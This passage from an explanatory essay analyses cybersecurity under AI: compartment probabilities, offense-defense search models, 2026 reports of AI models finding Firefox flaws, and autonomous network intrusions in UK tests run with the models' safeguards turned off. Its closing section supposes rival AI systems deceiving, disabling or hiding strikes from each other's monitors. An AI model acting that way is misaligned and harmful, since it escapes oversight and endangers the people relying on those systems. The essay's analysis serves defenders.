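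Persistence also improves the attacker's chances. Suppose the first attacker, with a chance of 0.1 at each barrier, can make 20 attempts at each and keeps every barrier they have passed. They then pass each barrier with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88, and all three with probability 0.68, even without a shared part. If the defender instead restores every compartment after each attempt, the attacker has to pass all three barriers in a single attempt, and the probability of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is only 0.02. Restarting compartments from clean copies therefore helps a lot, at least if the attacker's chances are independent from one attempt to the next. They often aren't, since an attacker who has found a reliable flaw can use it again after every restart.

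The same goes for the barriers. Three virtual machines running the same version of Linux are closer to one barrier than to three.

### When the exposed part is the target

This arithmetic doesn't help if the attacker wants something already in the first compartment. A sandbox can stop a web page's process from reading the files on a laptop. But if the page is the user's email, an attacker who takes over the process displaying it can read the messages without escaping the sandbox. CaMeL's separation of plans from content has a similar limit, since an attacker who deceives the quarantined model can still choose the value it returns.

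On a surveillance flight, the pictures from the Little Bird's camera are the purpose of the mission, even though the camera was supposed to be the harmless part. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the camera can also lock onto a spot on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter then circles it. An attacker in the camera's compartment could presumably choose where the helicopter circles. The mission manager checks the camera's data and the geofence limits how far the aircraft can go, but a false position inside the permitted area would look like a real one.

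Attackers can also send harmful commands through the permitted channel if they steal an authorised user's access. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, on the grounds that it would be a mistake to restrict a military operator in advance. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has taken over the ground station and can send genuine commands. They could release a drone's parachute while it is climbing, or raise the limit on how fast it pitches. One popular autopilot accepts any limit up to 1,800 degrees a second, although a rate of 221 is enough to cause a crash when combined with some other settings.

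Amorim and colleagues give simulated drones a monitor that checks each command against rules, such as not deploying the parachute during a climb. They use seL4 to separate the monitor and the flight software from the network drivers, so an attacker who controls a driver can't bypass the checks. The monitor can block only the harmful commands that somebody wrote a rule for, and a rule that is too strict could stop an operator from doing something necessary in an emergency.

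Sometimes engineers can divide the target itself. The phone could keep the door lock's key in a separate chip that signs commands but never reveals the key. An attacker who controls the phone then can't copy the key and use it next month, but can still make the chip sign a command to open the door now. The chip would be a confused deputy unless it had its own button that the owner had to press for every command.

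## What remains when attackers and defenders are both very capable

The Red Team that attacked the Little Bird had six weeks, and the person who fuzzed lean-zip had a weekend. AI systems can now search for flaws around the clock for both attackers and defenders. Which side this helps depends largely on whether the flaws run out.

### Can a system be unhackable?

The debate mentioned earlier, about whether flaws are omnipresent, began in 2022 on the forum LessWrong, when a programmer asked how much improving computer security would reduce the danger from AI. The programmer thought unhackable systems were quite possible, and gave seL4 and RockSalt as examples. If a flaw exists only where someone has put it, a finished program has a limited number of flaws, and enough work could remove them all.

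Several people with security experience disagreed. One pointed out that attackers can ignore the defender's model, citing Rowhammer, and that somebody would first have to specify the correct behaviour of a large system that keeps changing. Another, who had worked in security for about 25 years, said that skilled testers with enough time still get full control of nearly any real organisation's network. On this view, better defences had increased the effort a break-in takes but barely reduced its likelihood, and an AI attacker would have plenty of time and expertise. Paying for security was also a problem, because a company that took twice as long to build a secure product might lose the market to a rival.

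The objection that formal verification costs too much is weaker now that AI agents can write a verified TLS program for about $3,000. The objection that proofs rely on incomplete models is stronger, since most of the known flaws in verified software were outside what the proofs covered, but it can be overstated. A Rowhammer attacker, for example, usually has to know the exact hardware and software and run their own code on the target, which they can't do on a lightbulb controller that never runs untrusted code.

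*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises a more basic doubt, which is that software vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense. Fractions are dense because there is always another one between any two. If flaws were like that, nobody could ever finish removing them. This may be true of all possible programs taken together, but a defender repairs one program of fixed length, with a finite number of instructions that could be wrong. The ten-wire calculator, for example, ended up with no errors. A finite number of flaws can still be more than anyone manages to find, so it matters how quickly each side searches.

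### Searching 10,000 places

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. They conclude that the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later. In their simplest model, a program has N flaws and each side finds a random selection of them. If A is the number the attacker has the effort to find, and D the number for the defender, the attacker can expect to end up with

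min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

flaws that the defender hasn't fixed. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender missed.

Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a flaw could be, and 20 of them contain one. The defender checks 100 places at random and fixes any flaws found. The attacker then checks 100 places at random. Each side checks 1% of the places, so the attacker would expect to find 0.2 flaws if the defender had done nothing. The defender misses 99% of the flaws on average, so the attacker can still expect to find 0.2 × 0.99, or 0.198. The table shows what happens when both sides multiply their effort by the same amount.

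| Effort on each side | Flaws the defender fixes | Unfixed flaws the attacker finds | Chance the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 checks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 25 times as many | 5 | 3.75 | 98% |
| 50 times | 10 | 5 | over 99% |
| 90 times | 18 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99 times | 19.8 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100 times | 20 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely look in the same place, so the defender's first 100 checks barely hinder the attacker. Eric Rescorla similarly argued that fixing flaws does little good because attackers would seldom have found the same ones, an argument Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss. When both sides put in a lot of effort, the defender has looked nearly everywhere.

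The last column is less favorable to defenders than the one before it. An attacker often needs only one flaw, and a defender who has checked 90% of the program still leaves an 85% chance that the attacker finds one. The defender gets most of the benefit from the last few percent of the search.

The two sides may also increase their effort by different amounts. If the attacker does 50 times as many checks and the defender still does 100, the attacker can expect to find 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 unfixed flaws.

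Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. If both used one AI model that always checked parts of the code in the same order, a defender who went first would already have fixed every flaw the attacker could find, even with only 100 checks each. Attackers could partly avoid this by using a different model or searching neglected code.

### Missing places and new releases

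The zero in the last row of the table depends on the defender knowing about all 10,000 places. Suppose 500 of them are missing from the defender's list, and one of the 20 flaws is among those 500. The missing places might include a forgotten server, a setting that no audit covers, or an effect such as timing that nobody put in the model. The defender checks the other 9,500 places and fixes 19 flaws. An attacker who checks everything finds the twentieth. More effort by the defender doesn't help, because it goes into places that are already clean. A small verified interface helps because a shorter list is easier to complete.

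The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, whereas real programs keep changing. Say each monthly release adds two flaws, and the defender removes a fraction d of the existing flaws before the next release. The number of flaws just after a release, F, then settles where

F = (1 − d)F + 2, which gives F = 2/d.

If d is 10%, the program stays at 20 flaws. At 1% the number rises slowly towards 200, and at 50% it falls to 4. Even a defender who finds every flaw within the month has two after each release, unless they search the new version before publishing it. Searching before release also gives the defender a head start over attackers, at least when the code isn't public.

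Garfinkel and Dafoe predict that defenders will gain decisively in the long run if their tools can find a large majority of flaws, and find them faster than new ones arrive. They consider the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

### The flaws AI found in 2026

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) argues that Firefox is approaching that point. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about.) Claude Opus 4.6 first found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many as it fixed in all of 2025. An early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in a single release in April.

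Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that people can discover and the model can't. It has also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so it doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds. Firefox is complicated, but its developers built it in modules so that people could reason about it. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all.

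The 271 flaws probably varied widely in importance. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that the official advisory for that release listed more than 40 catalogued vulnerabilities and credited only three to Claude, which suggests that many of the 271 were less severe.

Finding many flaws also doesn't show how many are left. Someone who finds ten can't tell from that number alone whether the program had 20 or 2,000. The overlap between separate searches would be better evidence. In the example, two random searches of 5,000 places would each find about ten flaws, with about five in common, and 10 × 10 ÷ 5 gives the true total of 20. Two searches of 100 places would almost never find the same flaw, so they would rarely give an estimate.

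Anthropic's disclosure program offers a hint of such overlap. Ben Asher and colleagues report that by March 2026, Claude had found more than 500 zero-days in well-tested open-source software. Anthropic (2026) now publishes separate running totals for raw candidates, findings reported to a project's maintainers, findings the maintainers have acknowledged, and findings they have patched. In the November 2 update, the reported and acknowledged totals were lower than a month before, because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reports duplicated each other and had also withdrawn some. Duplicates would be expected as a search nears its end, but they may only reflect poor counting, since one bug can cause several different crashes.

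Other figures suggest that the supply of vulnerabilities is still large. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A fall in the number of vulnerabilities found despite steady searching would be much better evidence for Mozilla's view than a record month.

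Mozilla says it could be wrong if AI writes more of the code and programs become too complicated for people to understand. Flaws could then become harder to find at least as fast as the tools improve. In the release example, there would be more than two new flaws a month, and the fraction d would also change for the worse.

### The UK's hardened test network

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) gives the results for the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. That simulation took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew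 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models during the attacks. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

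The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model extra access. The missing security team may matter a good deal, because in tests described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved every single-task challenge in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but only 52% of those in evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular may have meant something stricter by "hardened" than the institute did, though the extra access could also explain part of the difference in results.

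Twelve successes in twelve independent runs would imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. All the runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks. The test resembles the search model's case in which only the attacker works harder, because nobody was repairing the network while the models searched it. It is strong evidence that good current practice doesn't keep out the best models when nobody is monitoring the network, but it doesn't show whether they could break a device whose software and circuits have been verified together.

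### Who expects to gain

Mozilla argues that making flaws cheaper to find helps defenders. When people can find flaws that machines can't, an attacker can pay for months of expert work looking for one flaw, but a defender can't afford that work on every part of a browser. If machines can find every flaw that people can, the defender can search the whole browser cheaply.

David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the argument. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, which is ideal for automation, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI often has no clear signal of success, and it acts on the system it is supposed to protect. A bad patch or firewall rule can shut down a business as thoroughly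 as an attack, so a person has to approve each step and take responsibility for it.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) adds that attackers need only one route that works, while defenders have to consider all of them. Suppose a network has 100 independent routes to its data, each behind three barriers, and an attacker has a 10% chance of passing each barrier. The chance that at least one route works is about 10%. If the chance at each barrier doubles to 20%, the total rises to about 55%. Defenders can benefit from the same effect, since halving the chance at each barrier from 20% to 10% brings the total back down to about 10%.

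Mozilla and Chismon are partly talking about different defenders. Mozilla owns Firefox's code, can test a fix before releasing it, and can send it to nearly every user. A water company may run control software that its maker no longer updates. In the search model, finding a flaw is the same as fixing it, but this company could find all 20 flaws and fix none. Attackers might even learn where to look from fixes for newer versions of the same software.

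*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines the balance between attackers and defenders for what it calls trailing-edge organizations. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* lists open-source projects, small and medium-sized businesses, and operators of old industrial control systems in water and electricity as groups that need outside help, and recommends that a coalition of companies provide tools, money and expertise. For a control system that nobody can patch, compartments are probably the better investment. A water company could send its readings out through a one-way link and accept commands only from a machine on site.

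Recent attacks in Britain fit this picture of neglected systems. In early November, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers were mostly exploiting familiar failures faster and more cheaply.

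In the short run, Chismon seems right about most organisations, and Mozilla may be right about software whose makers can search all of it and deliver fixes quickly. The long-run outcome depends on how much old software people manage to replace or confine.

### One AI system against another

Suppose two advanced AI systems, run by rival owners, are equally good at finding flaws and have both fixed every flaw they could. Each still has to sense its surroundings, accept updates and trade, which leaves it partly exposed to the other. One might be able to use that exposure to disable the other, deceive it, or only make it use more resources.

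Disabling a well-repaired system should be the hardest of these. The attacker would need to find a part of the system that the defender hasn't mapped, exploit a false assumption about the hardware, or control something the system can't do without, such as its power supply or update keys. A weakness in widely used cryptography, like those Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, could be especially dangerous if it allowed forged updates and only one side knew about it.

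Whether such an attack rewards striking first is a separate question from how few resources it takes. Garfinkel and Dafoe make this distinction, following earlier writers on war. In a simple illustration, each system has a probability p of disabling the other with one strike, and a victim that still works strikes back once.

| Chance that a strike works (p) | Risk of being disabled if you strike first | Risk if the other strikes first |
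|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 90% |

Suppose each strike disables its target with probability p. A side that strikes first is disabled only if its strike fails and the reply works, which has probability p(1 − p). A side that waits and is attacked is disabled with probability p. Striking first therefore lowers the risk by p², which is one percentage point when p is 10% and 81 when p is 90%. If neither side strikes, both are safe, so the temptation to strike comes from fear that the other will go first. Lowering p weakens that temptation and also makes attacks less likely to succeed.

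A reserve that the first strike can't reach helps even more. If each system could strike back even after its main installation was destroyed, both would face a risk of p regardless of which struck first, so striking first would give no advantage. The reserve would need different hardware, software and update keys, or one flaw might disable it along with the main installation.

Fast repair gives the owner of a secret exploit a reason to use it soon. If the other side fixes half of its remaining flaws every month, the exploit has less than a 2% chance of still working after six months. If the other side fixes 1% a month, the chance is 94% and the owner can wait. Better searching lowers p in the long run, but it may increase the pressure to act while p is still high.

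Deceiving the other system is easier, because false sensor readings and dishonest offers don't require a flaw in it. An attacker might quote slightly false prices or report deliveries that never happened. Patient attackers mostly gain more this way, since a small fraud earns more the longer it goes unnoticed, and the victim can still respond once it detects the fraud. The exception is a lie that triggers one large, irreversible action, as in the KelpDAO theft. Deception can also hide a disabling strike from the victim's monitors, or make a system wrongly conclude that it is under attack. Requiring more than one source of information before retaliating would reduce the danger of a false alarm, but it would also slow the response to a real attack.

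Raising the other system's costs is the hardest attack to prevent. If a bogus trade offer costs a cent to send and ten cents to check, the sender can make the victim spend ten times as much as it spends itself. This gives little reason to strike first, because the victim can still retaliate, including in the same way. The victim can also limit the waste by requiring a deposit for each offer, or by giving every partner a fixed share of its capacity, as the calculator does with its ten wires.
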